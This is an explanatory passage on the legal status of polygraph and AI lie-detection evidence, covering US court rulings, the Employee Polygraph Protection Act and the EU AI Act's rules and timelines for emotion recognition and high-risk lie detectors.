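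In *United States v. Cordoba*, a federal appeals court told trial judges to assess polygraph evidence case by case instead of excluding it automatically. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, federal courts that follow *Cordoba* have still always excluded it because of its error rates and the lack of standards for giving the test. They also rely on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

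State courts vary more. Many exclude the polygraph, while New Mexico leaves the decision to the trial judge. Massachusetts requires proof that the examiner has done well in proficiency exams, which is useful but does not show that the method works. Some courts admit a result if both sides agreed before the test to allow it, but their agreement doesn't make the result more accurate.

Edward Scheffer, the airman in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), had been helping Air Force investigators with drug cases. He passed a polygraph test in which he denied having used drugs since enlisting. His urine then tested positive for methamphetamine, and he said he had not knowingly taken any. He wanted to present the polygraph result at his court-martial, but military rules barred all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, partly because scientists were still "extremely polarized" about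 the polygraph's reliability. The Court did not decide whether Scheffer's result was right, and the urine test could not have settled that either, because it could not show whether he believed his denial.

Private employers face a stricter law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most of them from giving lie detector tests to applicants or staff. The Act also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices. Some security firms and drug companies may use the polygraph, and any employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the property and is reasonably suspected. The dentist with the missing $900 could therefore ask the receptionist to take one if there was evidence against her besides the key, but could not dismiss her on the chart alone. The law exempts federal, state and local government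 employers, including the agencies that use screening most.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates these systems according to their use, and its main requirements for lie detectors do not apply yet. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Use | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education from people's bodies or behaviour | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
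| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | Generally required | 2 August 2026 |
| AI polygraphs and similar tools for police or border control | High-risk, so legal if they meet the requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping police assess the risk that a person will offend, on the basis of verified facts | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

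The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment kept the duty to inform people, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define "similar tools" broadly enough to include voice stress analysis, eye tracking, pupil measurement, brain imaging and software that interprets fleeting facial expressions. A developer can't avoid the high-risk class by having a human make the final decision. The class would cover software that gives a border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator" during an interview, an example from the Commission's *Migration,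 asylum and border control management*.

The ban on inferring emotions applies to employers. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend it to job applicants and to inferences about intentions, and warn developers not to evade it by calling an emotion an "attitude". An employer who used software to read hostility in a worker's face would therefore break the law, and calling the result a loyalty score would probably not change that. A nuclear operator might try to rely on the safety exception.

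The rules on lie detectors at work are less clear. The guidelines on banned practices mention them as a use of emotion recognition, while the later draft treats detecting deception as a different purpose. But under that draft, a lie detector may also count as emotion recognition if it uses fear as a sign of lying. So a developer who tells police that the system works by detecting fear may be describing a product that employers cannot use.

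The ban on predicting crime has a large exception for systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives as an example of a banned use police predictions based solely on biometric data such as facial features. Flagging an 18-year-old as a future offender because of a slow pulse would probably be illegal for the same reason. A parole board could use a tool that added brain scans to a prisoner's record, because the conviction is a verifiable fact, but the tool would count as high-risk. The ban on emotion recognition at work does not stop a supermarket from using cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards.

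For high-risk systems, the Act requires testing, documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It does not set a maximum error rate. The technical standards meant to fill in the details are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service. Providers of lie detectors for police and border guards can also assess their own compliance without an outside body. A developer could therefore meet the European requirements without an independent repeat or a sealed field trial.
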